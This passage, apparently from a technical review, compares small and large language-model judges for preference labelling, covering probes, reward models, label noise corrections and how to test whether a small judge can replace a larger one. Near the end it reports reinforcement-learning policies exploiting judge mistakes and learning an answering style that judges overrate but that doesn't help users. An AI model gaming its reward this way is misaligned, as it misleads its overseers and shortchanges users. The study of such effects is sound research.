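| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

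Scores on the general set are weighted accuracy, and scores on the science set are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1. On the science set, the probe nearly doubled the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score. On the general set, the probe's advantage over the generated verdict shrank from 36 points at 1.7 billion parameters to under 3 at 8 billion.

### How much of the gap is unexpressed ability

Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain useful judgements that their written verdicts don't convey. The paper's more detailed results suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

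On the science set, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's generated verdicts were right on 59% of criteria and the probe's on 84%. Most of the errors in the generated verdicts were wrong acceptances (34% of all verdicts, compared with 4% for wrong rejections). GPT-4o marked roughly 60% of the criteria as met, judging by the published error rates, so a judge that always answered "met" would have done about as well as the generated verdicts. The Yes/No readout is probably just as lenient, and its cutoff stayed at 0.5 while the probe's was tuned. Tuning its cutoff too might have closed some of the gap with the probe without access to activations.

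Leniency matters less for preference labels because it affects both answers and mostly cancels out. The probe ranked 88.8% of the science pairs in the same order as GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues compared the probe's result with those of other reward models but not with those of the other two readouts, so its advantage over those readouts on preference pairs is unknown.

Another reason for doubt is that a probe on the first of the model's 28 layers already scored 0.738, compared with 0.833 for a probe on the layer that Xie and colleagues selected in that test. After one layer, a model has barely begun to process the text and can hardly have checked a physics derivation, so the first-layer probe probably relied on surface cues such as vocabulary, the type of criterion, or whether an answer looked like a reference answer. Yet it closed about three quarters of the gap between the generated verdict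 and the probe on the selected layer. The further rise in later layers is better evidence that the model computes information that its verdict doesn't reflect.

The probe also needed little data, scoring 0.767 with labels for only 50 questions. It is unlikely to have learned to judge science from scratch with so few, but 50 questions may be enough to learn surface cues and GPT-4o's habits. When Xie and colleagues added answers from Mistral 7B and OLMo 2, models absent from the probe's training data, its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half the answers in that test were the original ones, so the probe probably scored below 0.741 on the new ones. Its overall score was still far above the generated verdict's 0.394.

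Fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's labels raised its generated score to 0.902 on the general set, higher than its probe's score, and to 0.708 on the science set. Writing the verdict is therefore not a major obstacle once the model has learned the labeller's criteria. A better prompt might achieve some of this gain, but Xie and colleagues used the same wording for every model size and allowed no reasoning. In *PRIMEAPE*, changing the prompt moved Phi-4-mini's English score by up to 21 points, so the generated scores may understate what prompting can do.

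### A policy trained on the probe's scores

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions. The training method, GRPO, sampled four answers to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 other questions.

| Judge that supplied the scores | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
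| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B generated verdict | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge with generated verdicts took 25.0 hours of judging time, 10.7 times as much as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Total training time differed much less, at 11.2 hours with the judge and 8.9 hours with the probe, because many judge calls ran at the same time and the policy still had to generate its answers. The 3,766 GPT-4o labels used to train the probe cost about $2.43.

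In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, a human annotator preferred the probe-trained policy's answer 72 times and the untrained policy's answer 6 times. The probe-trained policy also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions it hadn't trained on. These results are good evidence that a probe that takes little compute can supply a usable training signal.

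The evidence that the small probe beats the larger judge is much weaker. Their intervals overlap, and each policy comes from a single training run. GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies, so a probe that had learned GPT-4o's quirks would have an advantage. The larger judge had no such labels and couldn't explain its verdicts. Because the probe and the judge differed in size, readout and access to labels, the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. No policy was trained on Yes/No probabilities, and the human comparison didn't include the policy trained by the larger judge.

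The 8-billion-parameter probe scored best on the fixed science set but produced the worst trained policy. In the eight groups of answers that Xie and colleagues examined, the probe scored every answer above 0.95, so GRPO had almost no difference in scores to learn from.

### Probes that need no labels

A probe fitted without labels is a useful check on whether a probe's advantage comes partly from copying a strong model. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a probe by showing a model two texts and ending the prompt in two ways, once naming choice 1 as better and once naming choice 2. They recorded the activations for each ending and subtracted each ending's average to remove the difference between the digits themselves. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other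 and found the direction along which the results varied most. If that direction separates better first texts from better second ones, the model has represented the preference without anyone supplying a verdict. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so someone still has to establish that.

Maiya and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters from four families on six datasets of text quality and common sense. The label-free probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest Qwen2.5, even after the researchers averaged the prompted verdicts over both orders of each pair. Probing a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one from the same family. This is stronger evidence than the science result that models have ability prompting doesn't bring out, since these probes had no labels to learn from. However, the models date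 from 2024, and the prompted ones answered without reasoning. The researchers think the gap may narrow as models get better at following instructions.

Fitting the probes with labels improved them further on the kind of data they were fitted to, but made them generalize less well. When Llama 3.1 70B's probe was fitted on a dataset about the order and causes of events and tested on one about summaries, its F1 score was 0.58 with labels and 0.76 without them. The probe fitted with labels had apparently learned patterns specific to the first dataset.

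Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judging an answer takes much less capacity than writing one. They trained probes on small models to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores for answers to mathematics and science problems. The probes reached an F1 of 80 to 90% when separating high scores from low ones, but only 50 to 60% on the full five-point scale. Coarse sorting is useful for discarding bad training examples, but less useful for preference labelling, which often compares two answers from the same policy that may well both score high or both score low.

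The argument is also weaker for questions the judge can't answer itself. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's agreement with finance analysts almost disappeared on such questions, but recovered when the model was given a human-written reference answer. Better readouts and wording can correct leniency, position bias and unreadable replies, but they are unlikely to supply a missing fact. Reasoning can sometimes produce a result that wasn't in the activations when the judge finished reading.

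### Small models trained to judge

Besides using a probe, a developer can train the judge itself, most simply by fine-tuning a small model on examples of good verdicts. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, with written critiques generated by a language model. The trained model averaged 0.756 across three types of judging task, compared with 0.660 for the original Llama and 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini. Prometheus 2, an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge trained on feedback from GPT-4, scored 0.520. However, Selene Mini was less accurate than the original Llama on pairs of long answers to questions, at 68.8% compared with 73.0%.

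Judges can also learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several strong models discuss pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies. They kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the same verdict as the human vote and trained Qwen3-14B to write out such a discussion by itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and discussions that improved them. The judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, ahead of every specialised judge in the comparison, including two with 70 billion parameters. But the main comparison didn't include the original Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, so it doesn't show how much of the score came from the further training.

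The other option is a small reward model, which has no position bias and produces no written replies to parse. It can label pairs for DPO or replace the labelling step in RLHF. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models of Liu and colleagues have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million pairs. People verified a small part of the data. For much of the rest, the researchers either had strong models choose labels after being shown similar pairs that people had judged, or kept existing labels that matched an earlier reward model's preference. Across seven benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 70.9% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version averaged 79.3%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

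RewardBench is the one benchmark that most of these studies share.

| Judge | Data used to train it as a judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | None | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted, thinking on | None | 89.7% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | Feedback from GPT-4 | 72.0% |
| Selene Mini, 8B | 577,000 examples | 89.1% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | About 8,500 discussions | 91.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 26 million pairs | 85.2% |
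| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 26 million pairs | 93.7% |

In the second row, from Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, a newer 4-billion-parameter model with thinking switched on did about as well as an older 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than half a million examples. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the studies ran the benchmark differently. For example, the older reward model ArmoRM-8B scores 88.4% in Qian and colleagues' comparison and 90.4% in the Skywork one. The Skywork researchers also found that once models scored above about 80% on RewardBench, further gains didn't reliably carry over to other benchmarks.

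The harder RewardBench 2 is more favourable to trained reward models. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 78.2% there. In Lail's tests on most of the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 71.7% with one score per answer and 81.5% with eight. Part of the reward model's lead over the single-score result may arise because ties count as errors and the reward model's fractional scores almost never tie.

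A developer can download many of these reward models and needs no new labels if the preferences they were trained on are close enough to the developer's own. But an ordinary reward model doesn't take criteria as input, so a developer who wants shorter answers, or a different policy on medical advice, would have to retrain it on new pairs. Editing a judge prompt would take a minute. The probe from Xie and colleagues is more flexible than an ordinary reward model because the criterion is part of its input. Trained on science rubrics, it scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics.

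### When the questions or the answers change

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found that early fine-tuned judges did badly outside their own test sets. JudgeLM-7B was right 82.4% of the time on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%, but only 48.7% of the time on MT-Bench conversations, where GPT-4 was right 66.9% of the time. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the four fine-tuned judges they tested mostly scored well below chance. The judges had also become hard to prompt. Adding examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy by 14 points, and it still gave its verdict first even when told to reason first.

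In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from weaker, older models, then tested them on answers from stronger, newer ones. On Olympiad-style mathematics, every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. Retraining on those answers gained up to 7.6 points, and the retrained judges still did about as well on the older answers as before. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. In preference labelling, a policy's answers change as it trains, so a judge tuned on its early answers may become less reliable as the policy improves.

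Later work answers some of these criticisms. Selene Mini kept its lead over the original Llama when its developers changed the prompt's format, and it agreed with experts more often on medical and financial data. *FairJudge* (2026) reports strong results across three benchmarks for judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and argues that carefully prepared training data matters more than size alone. Reinforcement learning may also generalise better than imitation. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether two judges trained to assess single images could choose the safer of two images. The judge trained by imitation scored 49.4%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 82.2%.

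Still, in the table that Qian and colleagues published in August 2026, no existing specialised judge ranked above DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a general reasoning model with no judge training. To adapt their own judge to a new domain, they train it a little further on 200 to 500 labelled examples from that domain, which raised its JudgeBench score from 74.5% to 77.9%.

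## How label quality affects the model trained on the labels

A worse judge matters only if its labels produce a worse policy. Training combines thousands of labels, so mistakes partly cancel out if they are random but add up if they are in the same direction. When the mistakes are mostly random, the policy can be better than expected from the accuracy of its labels.

### How many extra labels random errors cost

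Suppose a judge gets each pair wrong with probability e, whatever the two answers contain. Count a verdict for answer X as +1 and a verdict for answer Y as −1. When X is better, the average verdict is

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

A perfect judge would average 1. A judge that is wrong 22% of the time averages 0.56, and one that is wrong half the time averages 0. Random errors therefore shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e. The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so to keep the same precision the developer needs more labels:

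labels needed = labels needed from a perfect judge / (1 − 2e)²

The table applies this to PaLM 2 and to three accuracies from Cao and colleagues' comparison of open judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Signal (1 − 2e) | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 0.25 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.28 | 13.1 |
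| The same Qwen with a rubric | 66.8% | 0.34 | 8.9 |

PaLM 2 XS needs about five times as many labels as PaLM 2 L. If each of its labels cost a twentieth as much, the larger set would still cost about 75% less, although the developer would also have to generate five times as many pairs and train on them. In the last two rows, a prompt with a rubric that adds three points of accuracy cuts the number of labels needed by a third.

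Random mistakes in the human labels don't change these comparisons if they are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. If people are wrong 10% of the time, each judge's measured signal is 0.8 times its true signal. Both PaLM 2 judges are then better than they look, but one still needs five times as many labels as the other.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, that the developer can always find more pairs of the same kind, and, most importantly, that errors are unrelated to what the answers contain. It also assumes that each pair is only weakly informative, so that a single label varies about as much with one judge as with another. Real judges make more mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, so the formula probably overstates the harm from those mistakes.

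### When more labels make the problem worse

Two hypothetical judges are each right 70% of the time. The better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, so length doesn't predict quality. The first judge is right 70% of the time whether the better answer is longer or shorter. The second is right 95% of the time when the better answer is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter.

With 100 labels, about 50 come from pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The second judge should choose the longer, worse answer in about 27 or 28 of them, but in a sample this small it could easily choose the shorter answer more often by chance. With 10,000 labels, it should choose the longer answer in about 2,750 of 5,000 such pairs, and chance will almost certainly not reverse that majority. A larger dataset therefore makes it nearly certain that a reward model will learn to rank a longer answer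 above a better one. The first judge's labels, by contrast, would become more useful as the dataset grew.

Training can also amplify a small, consistent difference far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on these pairs, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1. A judge with a weaker preference for headings would have a smaller effect in the same direction.

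### Experiments with deliberate noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how a policy gets worse as more of its training labels are wrong. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy, small by current standards, to write summaries or helpful replies. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers then made a chosen share of them wrong. The same reward model compared the trained policy's answers with those of its starting version.

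Ten more points of label noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, because going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. PaLM 2 XS has an error rate of 37%, close to the range where the win rate falls fastest, so a few points of accuracy from a better prompt would help it more than they would help PaLM 2 L.

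Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. They flipped all labels with the same probability, flipped labels more often on close pairs, or added a random error to each answer's score. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But all three kinds of noise are random, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a biased judge, such as one that consistently favours longer answers.

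### Correcting, weighting or discarding doubtful labels

A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × L − e × L′ ] / (1 − 2e)

where L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss with the label reversed. The same correction works for reward models. In the candle-wax example, the reward model's loss was 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one. If 20% of labels are wrong, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels. Without the correction the average would be 0.51.

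The correction makes the loss right on average but doesn't recover lost information. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples, the same factor as in the simple derivation. In a test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99, as did ordinary DPO with clean labels. On real dialogue data, whose true error rate was unknown, assuming 10% worked best and raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama's improvement over its starting version from 46% to 51%.

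None of this would help with the length-biased judge, because the correction scales up the preference for length together with the preference for quality.

A different approach is to give each pair its own weight. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the difference inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1, where p is the estimated probability that the chosen answer is better. If p is accurate, this weight equals 1 − 2e for a single pair. A label with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, while a near-tie with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. This suits a small judge that returns token probabilities and is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong, but a confident mistake keeps nearly its full weight.

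In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on four preference datasets after cleaning them in 13 ways. Reversing the labels that GPT-4o disagreed with led to a lower average reward than no cleaning on all four datasets, while removing those pairs led to a higher one on three. Removing pairs whose labels a majority of six reward models disagreed with raised it on all four, though a reward model also measured the results, which may have favoured this method. For a developer with a small judge, these results favour removing disputed pairs over reversing their labels when another judge disagrees.

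### Policies trained on PaLM 2's labels

Lee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of small against large judges. They trained summarising policies on labels from PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L. The policies were also XS-sized. Human raters compared each policy's summaries with those of the baseline, PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning made the summaries longer, the researchers also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length.

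| Source of the training signal | Wins against baseline | Wins at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Scores from PaLM 2 XS during training | 74% | 65% |

The three-point difference between the two sets of AI labels narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), and it disappears after controlling for length. A difference of this size could also come from the raters. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with the same large labeller and the same prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time instead of 71%.

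One likely reason the labels from XS worked so well, despite being right only 62.7% of the time, is the size of the dataset, which had 92,000 comparisons. By the formula, 92,000 labels from XS are as useful as about 5,900 perfect ones, and 92,000 from L are as useful as about 29,000. If 5,900 perfect labels are nearly enough for a model to learn what makes a good summary, L's more accurate labels would help only a little more.

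Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders probably also helped. When XS picked the same position both times, the average was often close to 50%, so the pair had little influence on the reward model. The reward model trained on XS labels matched 66.4% of held-out human labels, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on L labels. This 8-point gap is about half the 15-point gap between the judges, although the two comparisons used different test pairs.

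The most encouraging result for small judges is in the last row of the table, where XS scored each new summary from 1 to 10 while the policy was training, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred this policy to the one trained on XS labels 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, a policy that used its own starting version as the judge beat that version 66% of the time. The researchers suggest that a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, while a prompted judge can assess the new answers directly. For this task, how they used the small judge seems to have mattered at least as much as its size.

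### A better prompt, a less accurate reward model and a better policy

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a better judge prompt leads to a better policy. They trained two summarising policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, changing only the prompt used to produce the labels.

| | Base prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches human labels | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model matches human labels | 77.9% | 74.2% |
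| Policy beats baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Wins when raters compare the two policies | 41% | 59% |
| The same comparison at equal length | 45% | 55% |

The detailed prompt produced better labels and a better policy, but a less accurate reward model. A developer who compared the prompts only by reward model accuracy would have chosen the one that led to the worse policy.

The size of the gain is also surprising. If the judge's errors were random, going from 76.1% to 78.0% would reduce the number of labels needed for the same result by about 13%, which hardly explains a 59% to 41% win. Perhaps the two prompts led the judge to make different systematic errors, and the detailed prompt's errors did less harm once the policy began writing new kinds of summary. Luck could also explain much of the gain, since each prompt had only one training run. Even so, this is rare direct evidence that changing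 a judge's prompt can improve the final policy. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with XS.

### A 125-million-parameter teacher

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a much smaller model, OPT-125M (125 million parameters), on human preferences from half of a dialogue dataset, then had it label the other half. It agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Yet a separate reward model gave a 1.3-billion-parameter policy a score of 4.84 when it was trained on OPT-125M's labels, compared with 4.63 when it was trained on the human labels. Over five more random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. Labels from models ten and sixty times as large as OPT-125M gave nearly the same result, and in some cases OPT-125M's labels beat those of a prompted GPT-4.

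This result suggests that 60.6% agreement understates the quality of OPT-125M's labels. Where OPT-125M disagreed with people, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time, and the two answers were usually close in quality. The result isn't evidence for prompting, because OPT-125M had learned from human labels and GPT-4 had only a prompt.

However, one of Tao and Li's checks casts doubt on how much the labels mattered. They trained a policy only on the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the human label. Its reward still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, more than two thirds of the gain from the full set. Labels that were mostly wrong by the reward model's standard can't easily explain that gain. Before DPO, every policy also learned to imitate the chosen answers, and this step probably produced much of the improvement regardless of which answers the judge chose. The experiment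 can therefore show little difference between better and worse judges.

### Labels without a judge

Geng and colleagues removed the judge entirely. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from Ai2 in which GPT-4o scores answers from many strong models. The labels for that recipe cost about $10,000. In their version, Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters each answered every request, and they always labeled the larger model's answer as better. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

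| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Two small Qwen models, larger one always preferred | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs without reading either answer. Geng and colleagues' explanation for the result is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the chosen one needn't be better than what the model being trained can already write. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, the gains grew with the average difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. A second model, OLMo 2, also did about as well with the recipe as with the original data, scoring 55.0 and 54.8 respectively.

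The result has two limits for a developer choosing a judge. First, the size rule works only because the two answers come from models of different strength. It can't rank two answers from the same policy, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that including the policy's own answers improved results. Second, most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, code or following precise instructions. The choice between GPT-4o's labels and the size rule did affect results on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges open-ended answers and a judge's preferences should matter most.

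Benchmark averages can also change very little when the labels change. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with every label reversed lowered the average to 63.2. If reversing every label changes the average by only 1.1 points, the effect of swapping one decent judge for another could easily go unnoticed.

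### Swapping the judge in open training recipes

*Tulu 3* compared judges by training a model on each judge's labels for the same 10,000 requests and answers. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The paper describes the results as similar, with GPT-4o slightly ahead, but its detailed comparison names only the three strong judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the larger Llama, as performing alike. GPT-4o mini was the only cheap judge tested, and the test included no judge near 4 or 8 billion parameters.

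A more accurate judge can even produce a worse policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the paper's prompted judges, but models fine-tuned on data labelled with its scores were significantly worse. The team therefore kept a prompted Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The finding comes from early experiments and the paper doesn't explain the cause, but it suggests that benchmark accuracy alone is not a sufficient basis for choosing a labeller.

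### When the policy can find the judge's mistakes

In most of these DPO experiments, the judge labelled a fixed set of answers before training began. Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable judge because the policy keeps generating new answers and training rewards any that score well, including those that exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as correct. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Each judge then scored a policy's answers during training, for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policy on 1,000 new requests.

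After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were much closer in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, but the policies they trained still differed greatly. When a non-reasoning judge was used for training, its scores for the policy kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge, whereas a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't fix the problem. More reasoning led to better policies, but only after the small judges had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which goes well beyond prompting.

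The policies trained with reasoning judges got their high scores partly by learning a way of answering that model judges rate highly but that doesn't help the user. One of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These answers got inflated ratings from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 as well as from the small judges, so using a stronger judge wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem.

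### Good enough, or not tested hard enough

Read optimistically, these experiments suggest that small judges are already good enough for much preference training. On this reading, random errors cancel, mistakes cluster on pairs where they do little harm, and a policy needs only a rough indication of how to improve. PaLM 2 XS, OPT-125M and a rule that ignores the text all produced policies about as good as those trained on much more expensive labels. If label quality mattered a great deal, at least one of these crude substitutes should have produced a much worse policy.

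The pessimistic reading is that the experiments could hardly have detected the harm from bad labels. In Tao and Li's experiments, mostly wrong labels still produced two thirds of the gain, and reversing the labels lowered Geng and colleagues' result by only about a point. The policies were often small and had much room to improve, so almost any reasonable training signal helped. In most of the studies, the grader was also a model and may have shared the labeller's biases.

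The optimistic reading seems right for a first round of DPO on answers that differ clearly in quality, where the savings are large and the risk is low. It is much less convincing when a strong policy's answers are nearly identical, or for long reinforcement learning runs. Liu and colleagues tested small judges under such demanding conditions, and the judges without reasoning failed, even though fine-tuning had closed much of their gap to the reasoning judges on a fixed test.

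## How to test whether a small judge can replace a larger one

None of the experiments described so far varies both the judge's size and its prompt and then trains policies on the resulting labels. Lee and colleagues trained policies but varied the prompt only on their largest judge. Cao and colleagues gave rubrics to judges of several sizes but measured only label accuracy. Someone could combine the two designs fairly easily, but the result would mean little unless they decided beforehand how well the small judge must do to replace the larger one.

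### Judges, prompts and equal effort

The judges could be Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 as the strong judge. Each prompt includes or omits each of three parts: a rubric, a reference answer, and an instruction to reason first. This makes eight prompts and, with five judges, 40 combinations. Each judge compares the same pairs in both orders with every prompt.

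This is a factorial design, and its advantage is that it measures whether an addition helps the small judge more than the strong one:

extra benefit = (small with − small without) − (strong with − strong without)

In RubricBench, human rubrics raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 33.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 25.2, so the extra benefit to the smaller judge was 8.0 points. If both judges had gained equally, the gap between them would not have changed.

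The strong judge needs as much prompt tuning as the small one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested strong models on pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Each model received the researchers' rubric, examples of their judgements, both, or neither.

| Judge | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
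| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

A carefully prompted Kimi K3 leads an unprompted Fable 5 by 20 points. When each model uses its best package, the lead is 6 points, which could easily be chance on so few pairs. The replacement test should therefore give each judge the same number of candidate prompts and the same tuning pairs, then use the prompt that works best for that judge.

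The tuning and test sets should contain different requests, as they did in this comparison, because two pairs from one request can share an answer. The judges also need to be scored on the same test pairs. In Lail and Markham's experiments, a content filter blocked some requests, so the conditions covered slightly different items. Lail and Markham therefore repeated their main comparison on 1,710 items that the conditions shared.

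### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose the strong judge is right on 150 of 200 pairs and the small one on 142, with exactly one of them right on 50 pairs. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the judges are equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from the small judge being about 11 percentage points less accurate to its being about 3 points more accurate. A test with few enough pairs would almost never find a significant difference, even if the small judge were much worse.

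A non-inferiority test avoids this. The developer first fixes the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and accepts the small judge only if the interval excludes any larger loss. The table applies a margin of 3 points to four invented results.

| Test pairs | Small judge minus strong judge | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Result with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4 points | −10.9 to +2.9 | No | Undecided |
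| 5,000 | −1 point | −2.4 to +0.4 | No | Pass |
| 20,000 | −1 point | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Pass |
| 5,000 | −5 points | −6.4 to −3.6 | Yes | Fail |

In the third row, the small judge is certainly worse, but by less than the developer cares about. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on labels from small and large judges. Their result resembles the first row, because the difference wasn't significant and they hadn't set a margin.

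The margin should depend on the consequences of lower accuracy. If a strong judge is right 75% of the time and a small one 72%, and their errors are random, the formula from the previous section gives 0.50² / 0.44² = 1.29. The developer would need 29% more labels from the small judge but would still spend much less, because each label costs an eighth as much. If the errors are systematic, extra labels won't compensate for them, so accuracy alone can't justify the margin.

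### How many pairs the test needs

For two prompts on the same pairs, only the pairs on which exactly one prompt gives the right verdict affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the total and the better prompt gains 2 points, it is right on 6% where the other is wrong, and wrong on 4% where the other is right. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs that differ / gain²

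which gives 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size (its power). Testing each prompt on a separate set would take about 8,200 pairs per prompt if accuracy were around 70%. An extra benefit of 2 points for the small judge takes roughly 4,000 pairs, because it is a difference between two differences and so has about twice the variance.

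The same formula works for non-inferiority if we replace the gain with the difference between the margin and the true loss. Two different models disagree more often than two prompts for one model, so in the next table we assume that the models disagree on 25% of pairs.

| Largest acceptable loss | Pairs needed if the judges are equally good | Pairs needed if the small judge is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
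| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,200 |

A test set of 5,000 pairs would therefore be a sensible minimum for a 3-point margin.

### What to count as the right answer

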